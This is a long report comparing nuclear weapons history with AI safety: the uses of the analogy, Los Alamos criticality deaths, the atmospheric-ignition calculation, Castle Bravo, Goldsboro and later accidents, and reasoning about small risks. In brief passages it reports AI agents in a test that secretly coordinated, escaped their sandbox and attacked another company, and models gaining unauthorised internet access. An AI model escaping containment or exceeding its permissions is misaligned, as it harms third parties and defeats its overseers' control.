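# Nuclear Weapons History as an Analogy for AI Safety: Accidents, Safety Engineering and Deterrence

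## The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI, and what it is used for

People who build, study and regulate artificial intelligence often compare it with nuclear weapons. Some mean that AI could kill on the same scale. Others mean that governments should inspect AI companies roughly as inspectors check uranium plants, or that the United States should race for AI as it once raced for the bomb. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others.

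### Basic terms

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction. A neutron strikes the nucleus of a heavy atom, usually uranium-235 or plutonium-239, and splits it, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus. If on average exactly one of these neutrons splits another nucleus, the reaction runs steadily, as in a power station. If two do, the number of splits doubles at every step, and each step takes about a hundred-millionth of a second. Eighty doublings give $2^{80} \approx 10^{24}$ splits, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium, in less than a millionth of a second.

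A small or loosely packed lump of this material cannot explode, because too many neutrons escape through its surface. A nuclear warhead, the part of the weapon that explodes, typically holds a core too small or too loose to sustain the reaction, wrapped in ordinary chemical explosive. Detonators set off the explosive at several points at once, and the blast squeezes the core evenly, so that the reaction grows into a nuclear explosion. Most modern warheads then use this first explosion to ignite a larger one, driven by fusion. A fire or a plane crash can also set off the chemical explosive. Whether a nuclear explosion follows depends on the warhead's design, and this question is central to much of the accident history.

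A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developers train a neural network on huge quantities of text and other data, using thousands of specialised chips to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts the data well. Further training makes it follow instructions and carry out tasks. Programmers do not write its behaviour line by line. The finished model is a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it.

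Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), an essay for War on the Rocks, describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, in a closed environment without internet access. The agents set up an unsanctioned message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, escaped through a weakness in the system and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information that would help with their task. OpenAI had set the task but did not intend the agents to carry it out this way. Misuse is a separate problem, in which the model does what someone asked and the request itself is harmful.

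In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* applies the game of Chicken to the AI race. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. If one swerves, the other wins; if neither does, they crash. It is an equilibrium for one driver to swerve and the other to drive on, because the first would crash by driving on and the second would lose the win by swerving. Both swerving is safer for everyone but is not an equilibrium, since either driver could win by staying on course. An equilibrium therefore need not be fair or even tolerable.

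Deterrence means preventing an act by convincing the other side that the act will fail or bring them more harm than benefit. The best-known image of it comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In a 1953 remark that Kluth quotes, he compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life.

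### Who makes the comparison, and why

*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, reproduces a one-sentence statement that hundreds of leading figures in AI signed in 2023. The statement called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It uses nuclear war to indicate the size of the risk, without claiming that the danger would arise in the same way or that the same remedies would work.

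Heads of AI companies have gone further in comparing AI to nuclear weapons. A September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay by two experts on the problems with the analogy opens with examples (it also circulated in Russian, in Minval Politika's translation, and in Romanian summary, in Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*). Elon Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei of Anthropic recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his staff and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who drafted the 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt that such bombs were possible. Sam Altman of OpenAI often points to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the global body that inspects nuclear facilities, when asked how governments might regulate AI. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025)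 reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave much the same answer when an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer.

In Washington, the comparison has been to the Manhattan Project. A congressional commission on US-China relations recommended in 2024 "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, Gibbons reports, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". President Trump has also used the phrase repeatedly, according to Angry Planet's *The ‘AI as Nuclear Weapons’ Obsession*. Much of this talk concerns AI that does not exist yet. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials regularly compare the birth of nuclear weapons with the possible arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

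The same history is therefore used to support opposite programmes. Altman and Hassabis take as their model the inspection system that came after the bomb and was meant to limit its spread, while the commission takes the crash programme that built the bomb. Neither side misquotes the history, which is a reason to be suspicious of any argument that draws a conclusion about AI directly from its likeness to nuclear weapons.

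The critics of 2026 do not reject the comparison outright, and Gibbons finds it useful as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to one person. A US president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that others may use to do harm. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while AI executives answer to investors. Her War on the Rocks essay is harsher still on surety, the US term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control, because the AI business depends on getting as many people as possible to use its product. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast discussion, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent and should come before international frameworks.

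### The case that the analogy is useful anyway

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, examines how scholars use the comparison. She searched two databases of journal articles, a preprint server and the open web for English-language texts that paired AI with terms such as "arms control" or "atoms for peace". She then screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up the reference lists of the works she kept. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations, and works that only proposed extending existing law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons. The final set contained 43 works.

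She sorts them into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a transformative technology. Katja Grace studied Szilard's campaign to keep fission research secret, which had limited or ambiguous success, and Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies defeated the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concludes that AI developers should not postpone safety work until just before they reach powerful AI, because rivals would be close behind and little time would remain. The second area is international security and strategy, which includes the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), under which states would deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. The third is international institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is the most discussed model but is also much criticised. The fourth and newest is domestic safety regulation, where researchers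 look at nuclear power more than at weapons. They study liability law, systems for reporting incidents, and rules that require an operator to demonstrate that risk stays below a set threshold.

Hatz concedes nearly every difference that critics raise but argues that most are irrelevant, because researchers rarely use the comparison to copy a policy and so rarely need the two domains to match. She says they borrow concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help them state exactly how AI competition differs from the Cold War. They also collect warnings, and learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. Finally, they widen the range of options that people will discuss by showing that serious statesmen once considered handing the bomb to an international authority, as the Baruch Plan formally proposed in 1946.

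This is a good reason to read nuclear history, but a weaker reason to accept any particular lesson from it. Her selection rules favour authors who drew recommendations from the nuclear record, so their finding the comparison productive is weak evidence that it is. The borrowed concepts also bring assumptions with them. CISAC warns that treating AI threats like the acute effects of a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the arms race's most dangerous dynamics, and suggests nuclear winter, the slower climatic aftermath, as a closer match. A failed nuclear policy can serve as a warning about AI only if we know why it failed. Hatz reports the same worry from within the literature, which notes that we can't rerun history with one factor changed, that we have only one nuclear age to learn from, and that the surviving record may be biased.

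### The objection that the domains differ too much

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) sets out the differences in most detail. The central difference it identifies is that AI is general-purpose. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, so a treaty can allow the reactors and forbid those two activities. Klyman and Piliero see no similar way to separate the safe and dangerous uses of an AI model, because the same system that helps a chemist find a new drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

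AI and nuclear weapons also differ in who builds and controls them. States developed nuclear weapons and still control them tightly. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models built by firms in 2023 and two built by governments. Once a developer releases a model openly, nobody can recall the copies, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards with a little extra training.

The last difference is that Hiroshima showed in August 1945 that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, whereas people still dispute how dangerous AI is. The *Foreign Affairs* essay treats this mainly as a political problem. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all recently disclosed that advanced models left their test environments and gained unauthorised internet access, which alarmed Washington. But the incidents are remote from most people's lives and have not yet caused large-scale damage, so according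 to the essay they probably cannot sustain the pressure that lasting oversight requires.

The same essay also argues that the nuclear order was never as successful as its imitators suppose, a point that would hold even if AI and nuclear technology were identical. In 1963 President Kennedy foresaw 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and today there are nine, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty was not the only reason. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under heavy American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland were deterred by the cost, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to build the bomb and succeeded.

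The differences between nuclear weapons and AI weaken the analogy less than their number suggests, because each one undermines only some of its lessons. The fact that private firms build AI matters a great deal to anyone proposing a treaty between governments, but much less to an engineer asking whether two safeguards can fail together. Klyman and Piliero themselves acknowledge one important similarity, which is that both technologies need scarce physical inputs. Bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, and large models need advanced chips.

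### Three comparisons and a test

Part of the trouble with the comparison is that "nuclear weapons" stands for at least three dangers with different causes. One is that a bomb might go off by accident, in a fire or a crash. This danger comes from a country's own hardware, crews and procedures, and would exist even if the country had no enemies. The nearest AI counterparts are misalignment and containment failures like the one in July 2026.

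A leader could also use nuclear weapons deliberately, or threaten to use them to coerce others. Deterrence addresses this danger, but it doesn't prevent an accident caused by a faulty switch. The equivalent danger with AI is that a state or a criminal chooses to use it in an attack.

The race to build the bomb came before either of these, and began when physicists feared that Germany might get there first. Racing can make accidents and attacks more likely, but racers must choose how fast to develop something, and at what risk, before anybody has a finished weapon to threaten with. AI companies face that choice now, and so do the United States and China.

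Writers easily slide between the three. Kluth takes Oppenheimer's image of the scorpions and applies it to rival AI developers who dare not slow down. But a scorpion holds back because its victim would sting in return, whereas the developers are not holding back. Kluth fears that what they build will escape everybody's control, which would be an accident at the end of a race and does not involve retaliation. He later says the scorpions may be too optimistic an image and turns to the game of Chicken instead.

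From here on, this report treats a lesson from nuclear history as carrying over to AI only if the cause that produced the nuclear outcome is also present in AI. IAEA inspectors can account for nuclear material because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, and both are physical, scarce and hard to make. That cause is missing for model weights, which are a file that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. It is partly present for chips. Only a few actors have them in the necessary numbers, but, as Hatz notes from work on computing hardware, chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect, and released weights can undermine controls on hardware. A proposal for "an IAEA for AI" can therefore fail the test for weights and partly pass it for chips.

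Failing the test means only that the nuclear record cannot be used to judge whether AI is safe. AI may still reach the same bad outcome in a different way. The test also requires knowing what caused the nuclear outcome, and historians do not always agree on that. The usual explanation for 81 years without nuclear war is careful deterrence, supported by arms control talks and hotlines. The *Foreign Affairs* essay puts far more weight on narrow escapes, including one during the Cuban crisis of 1962, when a Soviet submarine came close to using a nuclear torpedo against the US Navy. If avoiding war in those weeks depended heavily on luck, AI policymakers have less to copy.

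## Accidents and wrong predictions in the early nuclear programme

Luck is hard to separate from skill in the record of nuclear accidents, which began two weeks after Hiroshima at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the bomb. Over the next 35 years, American weapons burned and fell out of aircraft, and an explosion threw one out of a missile silo, but none of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion. Physicists also had to predict what bombs would do before anyone had tested them. They correctly predicted that a bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere, but they badly underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb tested in 1954.

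### Two deaths from one plutonium core

In 1945 physicists at Los Alamos had to find out by experiment how much plutonium, surrounded by what material, would sustain a chain reaction. A core that is safe in open air can become dangerous when something around it reflects escaping neutrons back. So the physicists built up a reflector around a core by hand, one piece at a time, and watched neutron counters to see how close the core was to the critical point, where the reaction sustains itself.

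They could do this by hand because a small share of fission neutrons, well under one percent, come out of the fragments of split atoms after a delay, in some cases of many seconds. As long as the reaction needs these delayed neutrons to keep going, it grows slowly enough for a person to notice and pull back. Once the other neutrons can sustain it by themselves, it grows far faster than anyone can react. Adding a single brick of reflector could move a core from the first condition to the second.

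The physicists knew the danger. Early in 1945 some of them had built a machine that dropped a slug of uranium through a ring of uranium compound to pass this point deliberately for about a thousandth of a second. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin both worked on it. Richard Feynman compared the idea to tickling the tail of a sleeping dragon, which gave the machine its name, the Dragon. Malenfant's *Criticality Safety* recounts that the slug twice swelled with heat and stuck, producing a larger burst than planned, but nobody suffered lasting harm.

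On 21 August 1945 Daghlian was working alone at night to finish an experiment from earlier in the day. He was stacking 4.4-kilogram tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium core. As he moved the last brick over the stack, he saw from the counters that adding it would take the core past the critical point. He drew his hand back, and the brick slipped and fell onto the middle of the stack. He pushed it off at once and took the stack apart. He had received about 510 rem of radiation, and a dose of roughly 400 rem kills half of those who go untreated. He died about four weeks later. A guard in the building received about 50 rem. According to Malenfant (1996), in *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents*, the laboratory then forbade anyone to do hazardous experiments alone.

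Nine months later, on 21 May 1946, Slotin's colleague Alvin Graves, who was to carry on the work while Slotin was away, asked him to demonstrate a critical assembly. Slotin first said that he did not have the materials. He then remembered that plutonium cores were in the building, ready for checks before the coming bomb tests, and offered to do it "in about two minutes". Raemer Schreiber, a physicist working in the same room, joked that he would leave if it took two minutes and stay if it took half an hour.

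Slotin used the same core that had killed Daghlian, this time inside two beryllium half-shells. He held the upper half with his left thumb in a hole at the top and lowered it slowly until one edge touched the lower half and the opposite edge rested on the tip of a screwdriver. The screwdriver kept a gap open, which let enough neutrons escape to keep the assembly subcritical. Then the screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. Schreiber turned at a noise, saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat just as Slotin threw the upper half off. Some $3 \times 10^{15}$ nuclei had split, hundreds of millions of times fewer than in a bomb. Slotin received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014) lists the swelling, blistering and gangrene he suffered before his death. The other seven people received between 37 and 360 rem and survived.

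In a memo written a week later, Schreiber denied that Slotin had been negligent. The monitors were running, the observers had consented by their silence, and Slotin had put in wedges to hold the shell up if it slipped, though they failed. Since Slotin had nominally complied with the existing rules, Schreiber doubted that new ones would prevent another accident. An automatic shutdown triggered by the counters would have been too slow. Remote control would have protected the people, but with nobody there to throw off the shell, the burst might have become a real explosion. "In this case," he wrote, "Slotin was that safety device." Schreiber wanted several reviewers to see every plan in advance, each with the power to veto it, and anyone who had stopped being nervous about the work to be moved to another job.

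Malenfant, who wrote his review fifty years later in the format of a modern incident report, is much harsher. He describes an experiment done on the spur of the moment in a cluttered room, and he blames managers for failing to act on three earlier accidents. The two accounts can be reconciled because the rules in force required so little that Slotin could follow all of them and still work this way.

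After his death the laboratory's deputy director suspended all assembly by hand, and by 1947 Los Alamos had a site for running these experiments remotely. Accidents continued, and in April 1952 two people independently made the same arithmetic mistake about how many uranium plates they could safely bring together. Nobody had plotted the graph that the regulations required. The resulting burst was larger than either of the fatal ones, but the operators were working by remote control and received no radiation.

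Factories that processed plutonium and uranium also had 22 criticality accidents between 1953 and 1999, each with several causes. The rate fell from about one a year around 1960 to about one every ten years after the mid-1960s. Management attention and written standards helped, and so did replacing wide tanks with narrow ones. Too many neutrons escape from a narrow tank for a chain reaction to start, so a worker can make a mistake and survive.

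### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised a much larger worry. A fission bomb would be hot enough to make light atomic nuclei fuse, which releases energy. If nitrogen nuclei in the air fused and heated the surrounding air enough to make it fuse too, the reaction might spread around the whole planet. Teller took the problem to colleagues who included Hans Bethe, head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* discusses John Horgan's 1991 interview with Bethe, who recalled that Emil Konopinski's work had settled the question.

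Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the calculation up in August 1946. The idea behind it is simple. Hot air gains energy from fusion and loses energy as its electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The three physicists compared the two rates at each temperature $T$:

$$S(T) = \frac{\text{rate of energy loss}}{\text{rate of energy gain}}$$

They called this ratio the safety factor. If it stays above 1 at every temperature, the air always loses heat faster than burning produces it, and the reaction dies out.

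Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse with each other. The paper therefore assumed the worst case, in which two nuclei react whenever they touch and all the energy stays where the reaction releases it. Even under these assumptions, the ratio stayed above 1, falling as the air got hotter to a minimum of about 1.6 at roughly a hundred billion degrees.

The margin of 1.6 is less thin than it looks, because it comes from pessimistic assumptions and applies only at a temperature that no bomb of the time could produce. Reaching that temperature would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, according to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Even then, light scattering off the hot electrons would carry away extra energy and cool the air further. The original report still could not exclude some more complicated way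 of burning, acknowledged "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations", and called for more work.

This paper is dated thirteen months after Trinity, the first bomb test, which took place in July 1945. Popular accounts sometimes place it before the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but only references to it have been found, so outsiders can't check what reasoning the laboratory relied on when it went ahead with the test. In October 1945 Teller, who was trying to promote the hydrogen bomb, wrote that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. James Conant, a senior official who watched Trinity, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

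The best-known number from this episode, three in a million, is doubtful. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported on a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had run the project's Chicago laboratory. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the work if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that it came out slightly lower. Compton does seem to have been badly frightened, but nobody has produced a wartime document with this limit in it. The surviving calculation could not have yielded such a figure, because it compares energies and contains no probabilities. When a magazine article revived the claim in 1975, Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability and that ignition was impossible. Clark (2001), in a mailing-list post, had heard the figure but could not remember where, and most people probably learn it in the same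 way.

Later work supports Bethe. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain the reaction. The oceans would need twenty times more deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the igniting bomb would have to be hundreds of thousands of times larger than any ever tested.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb that yielded 15 megatons. Its designers had expected 5 megatons if everything went perfectly, according to Clark's summary of a memoir by Bernard O'Keefe, who attended many of the tests. The forecast is usually given as 6 megatons.

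The fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. Natural lithium is a mixture of two forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7, and the designers wanted the lithium-6. When a neutron hits it, the nucleus breaks into helium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium:

$$^{6}\mathrm{Li} + n \rightarrow {}^{4}\mathrm{He} + {}^{3}\mathrm{H}$$

The fuel was only about 40 percent lithium-6. The designers treated the rest, lithium-7, as dead weight. But a sufficiently fast neutron breaks up lithium-7 as well:

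$$^{7}\mathrm{Li} + n \rightarrow {}^{4}\mathrm{He} + {}^{3}\mathrm{H} + n$$

A hydrogen bomb produces enormous numbers of fast neutrons. These reacted with lithium that the forecast had left out, which made up more than half of the lithium in the fuel. Each reaction made tritium that the designers had not counted on and released a neutron that could cause further reactions. The additional tritium fused and released still more fast neutrons, which split uranium in the bomb's casing.

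Fallout reached inhabited islands to the east, and the Americans evacuated the people of Rongelap only after two days. It also fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the zone the Americans had closed to shipping. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. Both the forecasting error and the wind contributed to this, and the test's commanders knew before they fired that the wind had shifted.

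The error in the Bravo forecast came from the designers' assumptions, not their arithmetic. Like Konopinski and his colleagues, they were dealing with a reaction whose rate they did not really know. The ignition paper assumed the highest rate physically possible, whereas the Bravo forecast in effect assumed a rate of zero. The purposes differed, since a designer wants the most likely yield and a pessimistic assumption would have spoiled that estimate. But people also used the Bravo forecast to decide who was at a safe distance, and the most likely yield was the wrong number for that decision.

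### When the estimate itself may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg turned this kind of failure into a general argument in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose a group of scientists argues that some experiment has only a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. That figure is the risk if the argument is sound. The risk that the rest of us face also depends on the chance that it isn't, because of a bad theory, a model that leaves something out or a slip in the calculation. Write $X$ for the catastrophe and $A$ for the argument being sound:

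$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

In an invented example, scientists argue that the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion, but arguments of this quality turn out to be flawed once in a thousand times, and if this one is flawed the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flawed argument then contributes a risk of $10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-6}$, a thousand times larger than the scientists' estimate. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the scientists are mistaken, and making their estimate more precise would not reduce it.

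One objection to the formula is that nobody knows the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, so a determined pessimist can choose any value. A flawed proof that a kettle will not destroy the Earth, for example, leaves the kettle as safe as before. I think the objection is correct, and it means the formula can't show that an activity is dangerous. The formula still shows that a very small published figure can't be taken at face value unless there are independent grounds for thinking the catastrophe unlikely even if the argument fails.

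Several separate reasons supported the conclusion that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Fusion would release less energy than radiation carried away, no feasible bomb could reach the most dangerous temperature, and a separate group confirmed the answer decades later with better methods. Large fusion reactions also proved very hard to start on purpose, which is some evidence that nobody will start one in the atmosphere by mistake. An error in one of these arguments would not undermine the others. The Castle Bravo yield forecast assumed that lithium-7 was inert and had no similar backup if that assumption was wrong.

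### Goldsboro, 1961

Crews guarded against accidents with early American bombs by keeping the nuclear core apart from the explosive and inserting it only when they meant to use the weapon. In the late 1950s the military wanted bombs ready for instant use, so it introduced sealed-pit weapons, which had the core permanently inside. Any accident with one of these weapons therefore involved a complete bomb.

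Such a bomb can go off by mistake in two ways. First, a fire or a blow may set off the chemical explosive at one spot. Engineers guard against this with one-point safety, the requirement that setting off the explosive at any single point produce almost no nuclear yield. Second, the bomb's own firing system may run and detonate the explosive at every point at once, as it would in wartime. One-point safety does not protect against this, because the bomb is working as designed.

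In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor" because "four separate control mechanisms" would have to operate first. An officer who briefed President Eisenhower that year said the probability was so low that "it approaches zero". Both statements are in the records that accompany the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). A 1959 study by Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, put the chance of a spontaneous detonation at one in a hundred million. That figure excluded human error, and it was for spontaneous detonation, not detonation in a crash.

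On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Each bomb had a yield of about 4 megatons, some 260 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both arming switches were set to "safe". Each bomb also had safing pins, which kept its power supply off. The crew could remove the pins by pulling a cord from the cockpit. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled the cord and removed the pins.

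One bomb, Weapon 1 in Sandia's numbering, then went through almost the whole sequence of a wartime drop. As it fell out of the bay, it pulled free of its cable and its generator supplied power. Pressure switches operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the nose struck the ground, a crush switch sent the firing signal. The arming switch stopped the signal. Only the crew could set that switch, from the cockpit, and nobody had touched it. Weapon 2 fell without a parachute and broke up in a muddy field.

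| Step towards detonation | Weapon 1 (parachute opened) | Weapon 2 (fell freely) |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins | Breakup pulled them out | Sequence began, according to the 1961 Sandia report; a 1987 Sandia review has a pin coming out of only one bomb |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer and high-voltage battery | Both operated | Timer did not start the battery |
| Arming switch | Stayed at "safe" and blocked the signal | Impact turned it to "armed" but wrecked its contacts |
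| Result | Landed nearly intact | Broke up; the 1987 review says its chemical explosive detonated |

In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote an assessment headed "How I learned to mistrust the H-Bomb". The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act, and it became public in 2013. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes*, Jones counted four safety mechanisms on the bomb. One did not work in the air, and the breakup of the aircraft had defeated two more. That left one low-voltage switch between the United States and "a major catastrophe". He concluded that the bomb was not safe enough for aircraft flying on constant alert.

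Jones describes a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards at once. If each of four safeguards fails in one crash out of a hundred, and they fail independently, all four fail together in one crash out of $100^4$, or a hundred million. If the crash itself removes three of them, all four fail in one crash out of a hundred. The Joint Chiefs had counted their mechanisms correctly but had not considered how many of them an aircraft could operate as it broke up.

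The 1961 Sandia report, which became public in 2014, found that Weapon 2's switch had been at "safe" before the crash and read "armed" afterwards, although nobody had moved it. An impact could therefore turn the same type of switch that had kept the other bomb from detonating. Weapon 2 was still not close to exploding, since it had no high-voltage power and the contacts were broken. The report also recommended removing the cords quickly, work that had already begun. The National Security Archive at first read the report to mean that Weapon 2 had come closest to detonation, but corrected itself two days later after hearing from Schlosser.

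Experts now largely agree on the sequence of events and disagree mainly about how to describe it. In *The final switch*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) transcribes an internal Sandia film in which engineers say that some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed, and others that every switch but one had operated. The film also mentions thirty-odd other incidents in which this kind of switch had moved when it should not have. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense that same month, told officials in 1963 that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion.

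I find Jones's reading more convincing, but nobody can put a probability on it. We can't judge the significance of thirty unintended operations without knowing how many of these switches were in service and for how long. Somewhat reassuringly, the bomb with live power came down gently under its parachute, while the bomb whose switch moved had no parachute and hit the ground hard. The conditions that produced one half of the danger therefore tended to make the other half less likely, though nobody had designed the bomb to work that way.

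### Palomares, Thule and Damascus

The later accidents tested one-point safety instead. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above the Spanish village of Palomares, and seven airmen died. One of its four hydrogen bombs fell into the Mediterranean, and the Navy took months to recover it. The National Security Archive says the chemical explosive went off in the other three, but most accounts say it went off in only two and the third was found on land more or less intact. The blasts scattered plutonium over fields and houses but produced no nuclear yield.

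Two years later, in January 1968, another B-52 crashed on sea ice near Thule air base in Greenland. One crew member died, and all four bombs broke apart and spread radioactive debris. Searchers never found one of the uranium components. The aircraft was there because the Air Force kept a bomber circling above the Thule radar station, which watched for Soviet missiles. If the station went silent, the crew could tell headquarters whether it had been attacked or had only broken down. An accidental nuclear explosion there would have looked more like the start of a war than one anywhere else. Sandia had warned in its 1959 study that commanders might mistake an accident for an enemy's first strike.

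After Thule the Pentagon stopped flying bombers on routine nuclear alert. Michael Krepon points out in Arms Control Wonk's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2013) that this came seven years after Goldsboro.

On 18 September 1980 a technician working on a Titan II missile in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket. It fell about 20 metres, bounced, and punctured a fuel tank. The Air Force had detailed procedures for maintaining the missile but none for a leak of this kind, and officers argued for hours over what to do. Early the next morning the fuel exploded, blowing off the silo's 740-ton door, killing an airman and injuring 21 other people. The 9-megaton warhead landed near the gate of the complex but did not detonate or release any radioactive material.

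Sandia had been worried about these weapons before Damascus. A review in the mid-1970s singled out four types for "time urgent" attention because of the danger of nuclear detonation. They included the B28, the bomb that had fallen at Palomares and Thule, and the B53, whose missile version was the warhead at Damascus.

### What a record without a nuclear detonation can show

The Pentagon's official list, published in 1981, contains 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. According to the Los Angeles Times, Schlosser obtained records of at least 700 "significant" accidents and incidents involving 1,250 weapons between 1950 and 1968 alone. This larger count includes many lesser mishaps that the Pentagon's list leaves out. Neither count covers Soviet weapons, about which much less is public.

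In another sense, even 32 is too high a count, because in many of the accidents before 1958 the bomb's core was not inside it, so a nuclear explosion was impossible. These cases are evidence for keeping the core separate, but not for how a sealed-pit bomb behaves in a fire.

Still, no accident on either list caused a nuclear detonation. If $p$ is the chance that an accident causes one, the chance of $n$ similar accidents without a detonation is $(1-p)^n$. With $n = 32$, this falls below 5 percent once $p$ is greater than about 9 percent. The record is therefore good evidence against a chance as high as one in five and fairly good evidence against one in ten, but it can't distinguish one in fifty from one in a million. The calculation also overstates the strength of this evidence, since it treats all 32 accidents as equally dangerous and assumes every bomb had a nuclear core.

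After Thule, the weapons laboratories adopted a much stricter standard, under which the whole American arsenal should have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of accidental detonation per year. Confirming this by observation would take about three million years without a detonation, by the same arithmetic.

In the mid-1970s, Sandia's engineers found that they could not predict when a weapon would detonate in certain accidents, or even say how unsafe a given weapon was. That might have justified replacing the entire stockpile. But senior officials decided that, because no accidental detonation had occurred, they could commission more studies and gradually introduce better weapons as they became available. Replacing everything at once would have been enormously expensive and may well have been the wrong choice. Still, the officials' reason was poor, because a few dozen accidents could not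 have revealed a one-in-a-hundred risk of detonation per accident.

Krepon, who studied near misses for years, attributes the outcome to "divine intervention and plain dumb luck". I think this goes slightly too far. At Goldsboro, a switch installed to prevent an unintended detonation worked, and at Palomares, conventional explosive went off inside complete hydrogen bombs without producing a nuclear yield, as the designers had intended. Luck still played a part, because nobody had shown beforehand that these protections would survive the accidents that actually happened. The Goldsboro crash triggered steps that the designers had assumed only a crew would take. The Bravo designers had made a similar mistake when they assumed that some of the lithium would not contribute to the yield, but fast neutrons reacted with it. More years without an accident would not have exposed either mistake. Someone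 had to analyse the weapon's design and work out what a fire or an aircraft crash would do to each safeguard.

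## How nuclear weapons were made safer

Until 1957 most American bombs did not need that kind of analysis, because the nuclear core, or capsule, travelled in a separate container. Plummer and Greenwood (1998) write in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* that the weapon did not physically exist until somebody assembled it.

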